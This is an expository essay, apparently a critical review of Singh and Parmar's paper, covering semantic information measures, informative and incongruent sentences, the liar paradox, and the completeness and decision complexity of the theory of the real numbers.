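The models of a theory about the lamps are the worlds in which all its axioms are true. The theory whose only axiom is "A is on" has eight models and leaves "B is on" undecided. The theory with the four axioms "A is on", "B is on", "C is on" and "D is on" has one model and is complete.

In the same way, any consistent first-order theory T is complete exactly when its class of models is semantically complete, meaning that every sentence is true in all the models or in none. If T is complete, it proves or refutes every sentence, so no sentence is true in some of its models and false in others. The converse is harder. If the class is semantically complete, then for each sentence, either it or its negation is true in every model, and by Gödel's completeness theorem T proves whichever one is.

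Singh and Parmar use the completeness theorem in the same way to show that every incomplete theory has informative sentences. Their simplest example of an incongruent set is an undecided sentence and its negation, since each is true in some model but no model satisfies both.

Now let the admissible models be all the models of PA. The informative sentences are then exactly the ones that PA leaves undecided. They include the Gödel sentence, Con(PA), Goodstein's theorem and the negations of all three, so "PA is inconsistent" is informative. Everything PA proves is uninformative, including 2 + 2 = 4, Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and everything else that number theorists have proved by methods available in PA. If someone finds a proof in PA of a conjecture that has been open for a century, the conjecture was uninformative even while it was open.

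Whether a theorem is informative also depends on the axioms. Con(PA) is informative relative to PA, but not once we add it to PA as an axiom. Goodstein's theorem is informative relative to PA but not relative to set theory, which proves it. Adding a new axiom always makes some informative sentences uninformative and never does the reverse, so a theory with no axioms has the most informative sentences.

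### The content of a full description

This is nearly the reverse of how philosophers had measured information. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), Carnap and Bar-Hillel held that a sentence carries more information the more possibilities it excludes. They wanted an account of the information in a message's meaning, because the new mathematical theory of communication covered only how improbable the signal is. Their running example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible worlds.

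They start by giving each world a probability before any evidence comes in. Let m(s) be the total probability of the worlds in which the sentence s is true. They define two measures:

- the content of s is 1 − m(s), which is the probability of the worlds that s excludes;
- the information in s is log₂(1/m(s)), which comes out in bits.

If all 16 lamp worlds are equally likely, "A is on" excludes half of them, so it has content 1/2 and supplies 1 bit. "A and B are on" has content 3/4 and supplies 2 bits. A full description, such as "A, B, C and D are all on", excludes 15 of the 16 worlds, so it has content 15/16 and supplies 4 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel list the same figures for four independent sentences.

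They needed two measures because no single one had all the properties they wanted. If an observer learns the state of the lamps one at a time, content grows by 1/2, then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each lamp adds less than the one before, even though the lamps are independent, because statements about them overlap. "A is on" and "B is on" each imply "A is on or B is on", and content includes that overlap only once. In bits, each lamp adds 1.

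Two sentences can supply more bits together than the sum of what they supply separately. The sentence "either all four are on, or A is off and at least one other lamp is on" is true in eight worlds, so it supplies 1 bit, as does "A is on". Only one world satisfies both, so together they supply 4 bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel discuss a similar case and find it reasonable, since two vague sentences can have only one possibility in common.

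All these figures depend on treating the 16 worlds as equally likely. Carnap and Bar-Hillel thought this weighting was convenient for deduction but wrong for science, since on it no number of observed instances makes the next one more probable. They paid special attention to an alternative that gives the same probability to each possible number of lamps that are on, from none to four. On that weighting, "all four are on" has probability 1/5, content 4/5 and about 2.3 bits. A description with two particular lamps on and the other two off has probability 1/30 and supplies about 4.9 bits. The figure of 4 bits therefore assumes that the lamps are independent and as likely to be on as off. But on any weighting that gives every world some probability, a full description still has more content than any weaker sentence that follows from it.

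Karl Popper had reached the same ordering in 1934 without probabilities. He defined a theory's empirical content as the class of possible observations that would refute it, so a theory with more ways of being wrong has more content. A full description of the lamps is false in 15 of the 16 worlds, the most possible for a consistent sentence. Popper also defined a statement's logical content as the set of its consequences that are not logical truths. By that measure, "A is on" has 255 consequences in the lamp language, and "all four are on" has 32,767.

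Alfred Tarski studied such sets of consequences in general in the 1930s. He called one theory stronger than another if it has all the other's consequences and more. No consistent theory is stronger than a consistent complete one. A consistent complete theory contains exactly one sentence from every pair made up of a sentence and its negation, which for the lamps is 32,768 of the 65,536 sentences, and adding any of the others produces a contradiction. In Carnap and Bar-Hillel's words, a full description "says the most that can be said" short of contradiction. Tarski also published Adolf Lindenbaum's theorem that every consistent theory, PA included, is part of a consistent complete theory.

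A contradiction excludes all 16 worlds, so it has content 1 and an infinite number of bits. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result, remarking that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, took this paradox as a sign that the theory had gone wrong, because it measured information without regard to truth. He proposed to measure how far a sentence is from the most accurate description of the actual situation. On his scale, contradictions and logical truths both score 0. Philosophers still disagree about whether this works. Coghill (2025), in *Towards a Measure Theory of Semantic Information*, argues that Floridi's approach fails to remove the paradox and offers a new measure. *Floridi's Semantic Information Revisited* (de Medeiros, 2026) treats Carnap and Bar-Hillel's content as a measure of logical strength, not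 of how much a sentence tells someone about a particular situation.

A related objection is that 15 of the 16 full descriptions of the lamps are false, yet each has content 15/16, just like the true one. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) makes this point and adds that Popper required a hypothesis to survive testing as well as be bold. The objection is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that completeness rules out information, because the true full description scores highest on Floridi's scale, which takes truth into account. The dispute is about contradictions and falsehoods, and everyone in it ranks the complete and correct description above the vaguer truths that follow from it.

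### Information supplied and information remaining

So the same description appears to be both the best and the worst case. It has more content than any weaker truth about the lamps, yet someone who accepts it has no informative sentences left. These results are compatible because the first concerns the information the description gives someone who began with all 16 worlds open, while the second concerns the information that remains for someone who already has the description.

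If the 16 worlds are equally likely and n of them are still possible, the observer has learned log₂(16/n) bits so far and would learn another log₂ n bits by finding out which world is actual. The two amounts always add up to 4 bits. The table follows an observer who looks at one lamp after another.

| Lamps seen | Worlds still open | Content of what the observer knows | Bits supplied | Bits remaining | Informative sentences left |
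|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 65,534 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 254 |
| 2 | 4 | 3/4 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 2 | 7/8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 15/16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Singh and Parmar's result concerns the last column, and Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures concern the third and fourth. The zero in the bottom right corner means that the observer has nothing left to learn.

Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe this endpoint. They imagine someone who receives a series of messages, each of which excludes one world. For the lamps, the first message supplies only about 0.09 bits, since 15 worlds are still open. The fourteenth reduces three worlds to two and supplies about 0.58 bits. The fifteenth leaves one world and supplies one bit, the most of any message. Carnap and Bar-Hillel say this last step "completes our knowledge of the universe", whereas Singh and Parmar find no knowledge in the resulting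 state. A sixteenth message would exclude the only remaining world and so contradict the first 15.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) gives an everyday example with the same form, from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. The answer excludes one of the two possible arrangements, so the waiter doesn't need to ask about the espresso. The sentence "the espresso is for the other guest" was informative before the answer but is uninformative after it, because the waiter already knows the whole order.

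The problem is worse if the admissible worlds are those compatible with what an observer knows. Singh and Parmar's description of admissibility allows this reading, since it mentions observations as well as axioms and rules. Every sentence the observer knows is then true in all the admissible worlds, so none of them is informative. Yet Singh and Parmar write of a system that "admits knowledge (i.e., informative sentences)". On this reading, the informative sentences are ones the observer could still learn.

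A weaker claim does hold. Looking at a lamp supplies information only if both of its states were possible beforehand. It is therefore reasonable to say that learning facts of this kind requires more than one open possibility at the start, and Singh and Parmar's formal result supports this. It does not follow that some possibility must remain open at the end, which one would have to show to conclude that a complete description rules out knowledge.

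The weaker claim still leaves a puzzle about mathematics, where the alternatives to a theorem were never possible. Carnap and Bar-Hillel agree with Singh and Parmar here. Carnap and Bar-Hillel assign zero information to "17 × 19 = 323" and, relative to the axioms of geometry, to the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point. Their measures are meant for an ideal receiver who already knows all of logic and mathematics and draws every consequence at once. They add that for a real person the amount of information in such a sentence might be "rather high" in some other sense, which they do not try to define. How deduction can teach anyone anything is a separate problem, and it is easier to examine in a theory such as that of the real numbers than in the example of four lamps.

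Carnap and Bar-Hillel also measured how much information an answer can be expected to supply before the answer is known. For any question, they average the bits that each possible answer would supply, weighting each answer by its probability. One of their examples is a man called Jones, who is bright with probability 1/4, average with probability 1/2 and dull with probability 1/4. Finding out which he is would supply 1.5 bits on average. A certain intelligence test can be expected to supply only 0.25 of these, leaving 1.25.

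The information remaining on a particular question can rise as well as fall. Suppose the observer only wants to know whether all four lamps are on. At the start this is very unlikely, and settling it would supply about 0.34 bits on average. Seeing that A is on raises the figure to 0.54, seeing that B is on raises it to 0.81, and seeing that C is on raises it to 1, because the answer now depends only on D. Looking at D brings it to 0. The observer learns something at each step, even though the first three steps make the answer more uncertain. The figure doesn't always rise, because if A had been off, the question would have been settled immediately. Carnap and Bar-Hillel prove that, averaged over the possible answers to another question, the information remaining never rises.

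Engineers who design communication systems now use measures of this second kind. In *Goal-Oriented Semantic Communication for Logical Decision Making* (2026), statements that the receiver already believes with confidence contribute little, whether or not they are true, and maximally uncertain statements contribute the most. *Goal-Oriented Logic-based Semantic Communication for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning with Applications onto Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses both quantities. It scores the conjunction of two independent facts at 3/4, as Carnap and Bar-Hillel do, and separately calculates the uncertainty left after some evidence, which may increase. The remaining uncertainty is useful for choosing the next message, but a designer would not treat it as a measure of what the receiver knows.

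### The cost of collapse

The quantitative part of Singh and Parmar's paper is meant to go beyond definitions. According to the abstract, informativeness "cannot collapse into a single determinate state without unbounded energy cost". The result uses the same setting as before, a finite number of independent yes/no facts with all worlds equally likely, and relates two numbers.

The first number, K, is the average information in finding out whether a sentence is true. It depends only on the share p of worlds in which the sentence is true:

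K = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p)).

"A is on" is true in half the worlds and has K = 1. "All four are on" has K of about 0.34, the starting value for the observer who wanted to know only that. Singh and Parmar call K the "semantic knowledge content" of a sentence, but it measures the information the observer still lacks. K is highest when the observer thinks the sentence is equally likely to be true or false, and 0 once the observer knows which it is.

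The second number is E, the "semantic energy", which measures how easily the truth value of a sentence changes. Each lamp has a share, the fraction of worlds in which switching only that lamp would change the sentence's truth value, and E is the sum of the four shares. For "A is on", switching A always changes the truth value and switching any other lamp never does, so E = 1. For "All four are on", switching a lamp changes the truth value only if the other three lamps are on, which is true in 2 of the 16 worlds. Each lamp's share is therefore 1/8, and the four shares add up to E = 0.5. E is not energy in the physical sense, and mathematicians who study functions of yes/no variables call it total influence.

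Singh and Parmar prove that if E is above 0 and at most 1, then

K is at most the smaller of 1 and (E/2) × log₂(2e/E),

where e is about 2.718. If E is 0, then K is 0.

If we pick two worlds at random, the chance that the sentence has different truth values in them is 2p(1 − p). We can get from one world to the other by going through the lamps in turn and switching each one that differs. Each lamp differs with probability 1/2, and the truth value can change only when we switch a lamp, so the chance that it differs between the two worlds is at most E/2. Let q be the smaller of p and 1 − p. Since 2p(1 − p) is at least q, q is also at most E/2. By a standard estimate, K is at most q × log₂(e/q), and replacing q with E/2 gives the bound.

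For "all four are on", the bound is about 0.86 and the true value is 0.34. Most of the gap comes from the first step, where E/2 is 0.25 but q is only 1/16. Here is the same comparison for some other sentences.

| Sentence | Share of worlds where true | K | E | Bound on K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is on | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B are on | 1/4 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| All four are on | 1/16 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
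| An even number of lamps are on | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A is on or A is off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bound of 1 rules nothing out, since K can never be more than 1. Singh and Parmar calculate that the bound drops below 1 only if E is less than about 0.655, and they note that it constrains only low-energy sentences. With four lamps, the only sentences with so little energy, apart from the two constant ones, are the 16 full descriptions and their 16 negations, and all 32 have the same K and the same E as "all four are on". For the other 65,502 sentences, the bound does not restrict K.

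Later in the paper the bound reappears for "any sentence", without the condition that E is at most 1, and in that form it is false. "An even number of lamps are on" changes its truth value whichever lamp one switches, so E = 4, and the formula gives about 0.89 while K is 1. With six lamps the same sentence has E = 6, and the formula gives a negative number. The error is minor, because restoring the condition fixes it.

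The larger difficulty is that the bound requires energy for a high K but not for a low one, which is the opposite of what the claim in the abstract needs. A collapse into a single determinate state means that every sentence is true in all admissible worlds or in none, and such sentences have K = 0 and E = 0, the lowest possible energy. The energy also cannot be unbounded in a finite world, because E never exceeds the number of facts, which is 4 here.

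The energy E can also be tiny when a sentence is almost determined. With 20 lamps, "all 20 are on" is false in all but one of 1,048,576 worlds, and E is about 0.00004. Singh and Parmar claim, more carefully, that making sentences determined "while keeping them informative" requires a non-negligible amount of energy. But by their own definition, a sentence that is determined in every admissible world is not informative, and no amount of energy would make it informative.

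Energy, unlike K, also depends on which facts one treats as basic. Suppose someone describes the same house by saying whether A, B and C are on and whether the number of lit lamps is even. These four facts are also independent, and they fix the state of D, so they distinguish the same 16 worlds. In this description, "an even number of lamps are on" is a basic fact with E = 1. "D is on" now has E = 4, because changing any one of the four basic facts while keeping the other three changes the state of D. Both sentences are true in the same worlds as before, and K is still 1 for each. An observer would learn the same thing from each sentence as before, so it is hard to see how learning it could require an energy of E.

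## The liar sentence: splitting a paradox into incompatible statements

Every sentence about the lamps is either true or false in each world. The liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", does not seem to be either. Call it L. Normally "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the same principle should hold for every other sentence. For L it gives:

L is true if and only if L is not true.

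In standard logic L is either true or not true. Each possibility implies the other, so L would be both, and every statement follows from a contradiction. Banning sentences that refer to themselves would not help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives the example of two siblings: Max claims only that Agnes's claim is true, and Agnes claims only that Max's claim is not true. Neither claim is about itself, but together they lead to the same contradiction.

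If we replace "true" with "provable in PA", L becomes the Gödel sentence G. G is not paradoxical, because a sentence can be true without being provable in PA. The diagonal lemma applies to every property expressible in the language of PA. If truth were such a property, some sentence about numbers would be true exactly if it were not true, which is impossible. This is the usual proof that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetic sentences.

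In *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, Tarski (1944) argued that the paradox arises only if we assume that a language can apply the word "true" to all its own sentences and that the ordinary laws of logic hold. He kept the logic and gave up the first assumption. On his account, truth for a given language can be defined only in a richer language, and truth for the richer language only in one that is richer still.

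In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), Kripke objected that people use "true" without knowing which level they need. If John Dean claims that everything Richard Nixon said about Watergate is false, and Nixon claims the same about what Dean said, each claim would have to be on a higher level than the other. Kripke kept a single word "true" and left it undefined for some sentences. Sentences without the word get truth values first, then sentences about those, and so on until no new sentence gets one. L never gets a truth value, and no other consistent use of "true" in this framework gives it one. The drawback is that the language cannot truly state that L is not true, because that statement is equivalent to L.

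### Two symbols in place of one sentence

Singh and Parmar want to avoid both banning self-reference and changing the logic. They replace a paradoxical sentence with an incongruent set, a finite set of sentences that are each true in some admissible model but never all true in the same one. They call the replacement the sentence's incongruent normal form.

For the liar sentence they introduce two new symbols, p for "L is true" and q for "L is not true", and link them with two implications:

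- if p, then not q;
- if q, then not p.

The implications allow p and q to both be false, or exactly one of them to be true. They rule out only the case in which both are true, so p and q form an incongruent set. The two implications are equivalent, so either one would be enough. Standard logic applies throughout, and neither symbol refers to itself.

The normal form therefore keeps the fact that L cannot be both true and not true. It drops the reasoning from "L is true" to "L is not true" and back, on which the rest of the paradox depended. In symbols, those steps are "if p, then q" and "if q, then p". Adding them to the two implications makes p and q both false. Adding "p or q" as well, since L must be either true or not true, produces a contradiction. The normal form is consistent because it leaves out all three.

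As a result, nothing in it is specific to the liar. The same two symbols and the same implications would represent "'snow is white' is true" and "'snow is white' is not true", or "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday". Singh and Parmar acknowledge part of this, writing that they do not recover the original sentence's truth conditions and preserve only the "obstruction" to giving it a truth value. But the obstruction for L is that neither alternative can hold, whereas in the normal form either can hold on its own.

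The example also doesn't match the general method, which replaces each statement that a sentence is true with a new symbol and adds a constraint tying the symbol to that sentence. Applied to L, this gives one symbol p and the constraint "p if and only if not p", which is inconsistent. For circular sentences, Singh and Parmar keep only one direction, "if p, then not p". This is consistent but makes p false in every case, so the method produces a symbol that can never be true instead of an incongruent pair.

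The general theorem for circular sentences also conflicts with the example. According to the theorem, the symbols and the implications linking them can all be true together, but p and q are supposed to be incompatible. The proof shows only that the implications are consistent by themselves, since they all hold if every symbol is false.

### Paradoxes outside the method

Curry's paradox concerns sentences such as "if this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose the sentence is true. Then 1 = 0 follows from it. So we have shown that if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, and so 1 = 0. The argument doesn't use negation, and it would work for any other conclusion.

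Singh and Parmar represent this sentence by a single symbol p and the implication "if p, then a contradiction". They call the set containing only p incongruent, but their definition requires p to be true in some admissible model, which the implication rules out. They check only that p can be false. Elsewhere they set such one-member sets aside as degenerate cases, and they concede the method may not cover Curry sentences with nested or unbounded conditionals.

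The method also excludes self-referential sentences that generalise over what is true, and these can be quite ordinary. In one of Kripke's examples, Jones asserts that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and says nothing else about Watergate. Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and his other assertions about Watergate are evenly divided between true and false. If Jones is right, Nixon's assertion about him is true, so most of Nixon's assertions are true and Jones is wrong. If Jones is wrong, that assertion is false, so most of Nixon's assertions are false and Jones is right. Had Nixon made one more true assertion, Jones would have been wrong without any paradox. So the wording of such a sentence does not show whether it is paradoxical.

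Paradoxes that take infinitely many sentences are excluded too. In *Paradox without Self-Reference*, Yablo imagined an endless list of sentences, each meaning that all the later ones are untrue. Suppose one of them is true. Then all the later ones are untrue, including the next one. But if all those after the next one are untrue, the next one is true, which is a contradiction. So every sentence on the list is untrue. But then the first one is true, because all the sentences after it are untrue.

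Yablo concluded that paradox does not require self-reference, though philosophers still dispute whether his list avoids it. The list must be infinite to produce a paradox. If it stopped after a hundred sentences, the last would be trivially true, since none comes after it, and the other 99 would be false.

Schlenker's *The Elimination of Self-Reference* reports a further condition, noted by Jeffrey Ketland. The list is paradoxical only if its sentences are numbered by the ordinary natural numbers. In a nonstandard model, all the sentences with ordinary numbers can be false, because a true sentence may come later, at a position larger than every ordinary number.

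Schlenker also shows how to remove self-reference while keeping the truth values. He starts from a simple language without "for all" or "there is", in which sentences may be true, false or neither. He translates each sentence of this language, including its liar sentence, into an infinite series of non-self-referential sentences that have the same truth value as the original. Singh and Parmar need only finitely many sentences and two truth values, but their version no longer behaves like the liar.

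### Incompatible statements without paradox

Incongruent sets can also arise without a paradox. Singh and Parmar prove that every consistent incomplete theory has one, made up of an undecided sentence and its negation, such as G and not-G for PA.

The converse also holds. In a complete theory, a sentence that is true in one model is true in all of them. So if each member of a set is true in some model, all the members are true together in every model, and the set is not incongruent. A consistent theory therefore has an incongruent set if and only if it is incomplete.

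This weakens a claim that Singh and Parmar emphasize. They hold that incongruence is the "mechanism" that keeps alternatives open and so makes information possible, and that it is "strictly stronger" than the existence of an undecided sentence. But a theory has an undecided sentence exactly when it has an incongruent set. Incongruence is another description of incompleteness, so it does not explain how incompleteness makes information possible.

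They also wanted an example in which no member of the set is the negation of another. Their language has n predicates and a name c, and the theory's only axiom is that nothing satisfies two of the predicates. If the predicates are colours and c is a ball, then "The ball is red", "The ball is green" and "The ball is blue" are each true in some model, but no two are true together. None is the negation of another, because the ball may have none of these colours. The example works for any n ≥ 2.

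Singh and Parmar call this "genuinely multi-way" incompatibility, but any two of the statements already exclude each other. The lamps give a better example. Any four of the sentences "A is on", "B is on", "C is on", "D is on" and "the four lamps are not all on" can be true together, but all five cannot.

### Two results that need repair

The paper includes a lemma that every member of an incongruent set is informative, meaning true in some admissible models and false in others. If the admissible models are the models of PA, the set containing G, not-G and "everything equals itself" is a counterexample. Each member is true in some model, and they are never all true together, so the set is incongruent. But "everything equals itself" is true in every model, so it is not informative.

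The proof wrongly assumes that each member is incompatible with some other single member. For example, "Everything equals itself" is compatible with both G and not-G.

The lemma holds for minimal sets, meaning sets in which the other members can all be true together whenever we leave one out. If we leave out any member, the others are all true in some admissible model. The missing member must be false in that model, since the whole set is never true together. It is also true in some other model, by the definition of an incongruent set, and is therefore informative.

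Every incongruent set contains a minimal one, which we can reach by discarding members one at a time as long as the rest remain incompatible. The minimal set has at least two members, because each member on its own is true in some model. So in general we can conclude only that at least two members of an incongruent set are informative. In the example, these are G and not-G.

The paper also claims that enforcing one member of an incongruent set, by keeping only admissible models in which it is true, always rules out some other member. The set "A is on", "B is on" and "A and B are not both on" is a counterexample. Each sentence is true in some of the 16 worlds, but no world makes all three true. If we keep only the eight worlds in which A is on, B is on in four of them, and A and B are not both on in the other four, so each of the other two sentences is still possible.

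Enforcing one member guarantees only that the others cannot all be true together. In the example, once A is on, "B is on" and "A and B are not both on" exclude each other. The original result is correct in two special cases. If every two members exclude each other, as the colours do, enforcing one rules out all the rest. If we narrow the admissible models to one, at least one of the other members must be false in it.

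Singh and Parmar's theorem limits how much the number of true sentences in a set can vary from world to world. The limit depends on the sentences' probabilities and on the largest number of them that are true in any one world. That number is at most n − 1 for an incongruent set of n sentences, and 1 for the colours. Singh and Parmar describe incompatible alternatives as competing for a limited supply of semantic energy, but they acknowledge that the theorem holds for any finite set of sentences, incongruent or not. The quantitative part of the paper therefore has less to do with incompatibility than its presentation suggests.

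They also draw the practical conclusion that systems which tolerate incompatible assertions are "knowledge-capable by necessity", though they call the link to language models only suggestive. This conclusion does not follow from their results. An incomplete theory proves neither some sentence nor its negation, whereas adding both G and not-G to PA as axioms would give a theory that proves every sentence and has no model.

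To assert both without making every statement provable, a system would need a different logic. The philosopher Graham Priest, for example, accepts that the liar sentence is both true and not true, and rejects the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Singh and Parmar keep that rule, so in their framework a system can treat incompatible statements as possibilities but can't consistently accept them all.

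## The real numbers: learning from a theory that is complete

A complete theory has no incongruent sets and no informative sentences, so on Singh and Parmar's account nobody could learn anything from it. The theory of the real numbers is a harder test of this claim than the four lamps. It is complete, it contains most of school algebra and geometry, and people have been making discoveries in it for more than two thousand years.

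### Tarski's theorem

The real numbers are the points on an endless line, which include the whole numbers, the fractions, the negative numbers, and numbers such as √2 and π. The language of the theory has 0, 1, +, × and ≤, and "for all" and "there is" range over individual real numbers. Rabin (1977), in *Decidable Theories*, credits the axioms to the algebraists Emil Artin and Otto Schreier:

- the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order, including subtraction and division by any number except 0;
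- every number that is at least 0 has a square root;
- every polynomial equation of odd degree has a solution (one axiom for each of the degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on).

The list is infinite, but an algorithm can recognise its members. Tarski proved that the theory is complete and found a decision method for it. Tarski's *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry* explains that such a method determines in finitely many steps whether any given sentence of the theory is true. The University of California Press, which published the revised edition, dates the start of the research to 1930. A Paris publisher planned to publish the work in 1939, but the war intervened and only the printer's proofs survived. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, revived the project in 1948, partly because a machine might carry out the method.

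The result covers geometry too. A point in the plane is a pair of real numbers, and a statement about equal distances is an equation between their coordinates. One of Rabin's examples is the theorem that if two angle bisectors of a triangle are equally long, the triangle is isosceles. Tarski remarked in *What is Elementary Geometry?* that "elementary geometry" has no fixed meaning in ordinary speech, so he had to specify which sentences he meant. His sentences are about points, not arbitrary sets of points.

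### Removing "there is"

Logicians call "for all" and "there is" quantifiers. Tarski's method removes them one at a time, each time replacing a formula with an equivalent one that has one quantifier fewer. School algebra has a familiar example:

there is an x such that x² + bx + c = 0.

Multiplying the equation by 4 and rearranging gives (2x + b)² = b² − 4c. The left side is a square, and the laws of order imply that squares are never negative. So if there is a solution, b² − 4c is at least 0. Conversely, if b² − 4c is at least 0, the second axiom gives it a square root s, and x = (s − b)/2 solves the equation. The formula is therefore equivalent to

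b² − 4c ≥ 0,

which doesn't mention x, and the axioms prove the equivalence.

We can now decide a whole sentence, such as "for every b there is a c for which x² + bx + c = 0 has no solution". The part about x becomes b² − 4c < 0. There is always a c such that b² < 4c, for example b² + 1, so we can replace "there is a c such that b² < 4c" with 0 < 1. That leaves "for every b, 0 < 1". Since b does not occur in 0 < 1, we can drop "for every b" too. The sentence is true because 0 < 1.

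Equations of higher degree take more work. Rabin outlines a method due to Paul Cohen, which uses the fact that a polynomial's derivative always has a root between two neighbouring roots of the polynomial. The polynomial therefore has at most one root between neighbouring roots of its derivative, and its signs at those two points show whether it has one. The same reasoning then applies to the derivative, which has a lower degree, and so on until the degree reaches 0. In *Tarski's Principle and the Elimination of Quantifiers*, Swan proves the general result with ordinary algebra and no formal logic.

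Eliminating the quantifiers from a sentence leaves only comparisons between particular whole numbers, which we can check by arithmetic. Every sentence therefore has a proof or a refutation, so the theory is complete.

### Why Gödel's theorems do not apply

The theory has both addition and multiplication, and it proves every true equation between particular whole numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5. But it cannot express "x is a whole number". After we remove the quantifiers, any formula about a single number x is a combination of polynomial equations and inequalities. A polynomial has only finitely many roots (unless it is 0 everywhere) and keeps the same sign between them, so the numbers that satisfy the formula form finitely many points and intervals. The whole numbers are infinitely many separate points, so no formula picks them out.

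The language cannot express Fermat's last theorem, for example, because it cannot restrict its variables to whole numbers. The sentence "there are positive x, y and z such that x³ + y³ = z³" is true of the real numbers, since we can take x and y to be 1 and z to be the cube root of 2. Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy the equation.

A consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, or can reproduce it in its own terms, is essentially incomplete. The theory of the real numbers is complete, so no reinterpretation of its symbols will yield Robinson arithmetic. The rational numbers behave differently. Julia Robinson showed in 1949 that a formula in + and × picks out the whole numbers among the rationals. Gödel's theorem therefore applies to any recognisable set of true axioms about the rationals that is strong enough to prove the necessary facts about that formula.

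### Adding whole numbers

Presburger's complete theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2, ... has addition but no multiplication sign. Multiplication by a fixed number can still be written in it, since 3y is y + y + y. The theory can therefore express and prove that any whole amount of 8 or more can be paid exactly in coins of 3 and 5.

Presburger also removed quantifiers. The formula "there is a z such that z + z = x" means that x is even, and no equation or inequality in x alone has that meaning. So he extended the language with a way to compare remainders after division by 2, 3 and so on. With that addition, every formula has an equivalent without quantifiers.

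In this language, the set of numbers that satisfies a formula with one variable repeats a fixed pattern from some point on, as the even numbers do. The gaps between the square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, ... keep growing, so no formula defines the set of squares. A formula for multiplication would give a formula for the squares, so the language cannot define multiplication either.

### Thirteen balls

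The axioms for the real numbers have quite different models. In one, the only numbers are the real solutions of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients, so π is missing. But since the theory is complete, no sentence of its language is informative relative to the axioms.

An old question illustrates this. How many balls can touch a central ball of the same size at once without overlapping? Twelve fit easily, with a surprising amount of room left over. Isaac Newton and David Gregory are said to have disagreed in 1694 about whether a thirteenth would fit. Kurt Schütte and B. L. van der Waerden proved in 1953 that it would not.

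The question can be written as a sentence in the language of the real numbers. If the balls have radius 1 and the central one sits at the origin, a thirteenth ball fits if and only if there are 13 points that each lie at distance 2 from the origin and at least 2 from one another. This takes 39 coordinates, 13 equations and 78 inequalities. The axioms refute this sentence, so it is false in every model and was as uninformative in 1694 as it is now. But Newton and Gregory did not know the answer, which Schütte and van der Waerden later found.

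The disagreement arose because a person can know the axioms without knowing all that follows from them, not because anyone lacked an axiom. Tarski's method was already in print in 1953 and could in principle have answered the question without mathematical insight, but it takes far too many steps to be useful for a sentence with 39 variables.

### How long a decision can take

There is also a much cruder decision method, which works for every complete theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. A machine lists all possible proofs until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. Completeness guarantees that one of them will turn up. Rabin remarks that people who first meet this argument often doubt that it describes a real method, because we can't know in advance how long the search will last.

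Rabin also describes a tacit assumption among logicians, which he traces to Hilbert's program, that once a theory had a decision method, its theorems were trivial because finding them took no creative thought. Work from the 1970s made that hard to maintain. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that for some constant c above 0, every decision method for Presburger's theory takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of n symbols, for every large enough n. They also proved a lower bound of 2^(cn) steps for the real numbers with addition alone. This bound still holds when multiplication is included, because any method for the larger theory also decides the sentences that mention only addition.

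Suppose, for illustration, that c were 1/10 and that the bounds already held for short sentences. A sentence of 100 symbols about adding real numbers would then take over 1,000 steps to decide, and one of 400 symbols over a trillion. For a 100-symbol sentence about adding whole numbers, the number of steps would have at least 309 digits, which is more than any computer could ever carry out.

*On Time-space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (Bruss, 1978) showed that, for infinitely many lengths n, a method for real addition needs either n² units of memory or about 2^(εn²) steps, where ε is some constant above 0. Using less memory can therefore take much more time. The known methods are slower than the lower bounds require. In 2003, the computer scientist Stephen Cook gave an upper limit of 2^(cn) units of memory for real addition on a logicians' mailing list, which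 implies at most about 2^(2^(cn)) steps. For the full theory of the real numbers, *Complexity of deciding Tarski algebra* (Grigoriev, 1988) described a method whose running time depends mainly on how often a sentence alternates between "for all" and "there is". With few alternations, it is much faster than earlier methods. The sentence about 13 balls has no alternations, but its 39 variables are still a lot.

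These are worst-case lower bounds. They guarantee that some sentence of each large length is hard, but many long sentences are easy, and the bounds don't determine whether the sentence about the balls is one of the hard ones.

Fischer and Rabin's bounds also apply to the lengths of proofs, provided that a machine can easily recognise the axioms. Their result covers methods that are allowed to guess, so if every true sentence had a short proof, a machine could guess the proof and check it in less time than the bounds require. Some true sentences of modest length therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to read. This is also true in stronger theories such as set theory, since the same argument applies to any consistent theory that proves all these sentences and whose proofs a machine can check quickly.

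The choice of axioms can still make an enormous difference. Daoud and Pakhomov (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, compared two sets of axioms for the real numbers that have exactly the same theorems. One is essentially the list above. The other replaces the axioms about solutions of equations with the least upper bound principle: if some numbers satisfy a formula and none of them exceeds a certain limit, there is a smallest such limit.

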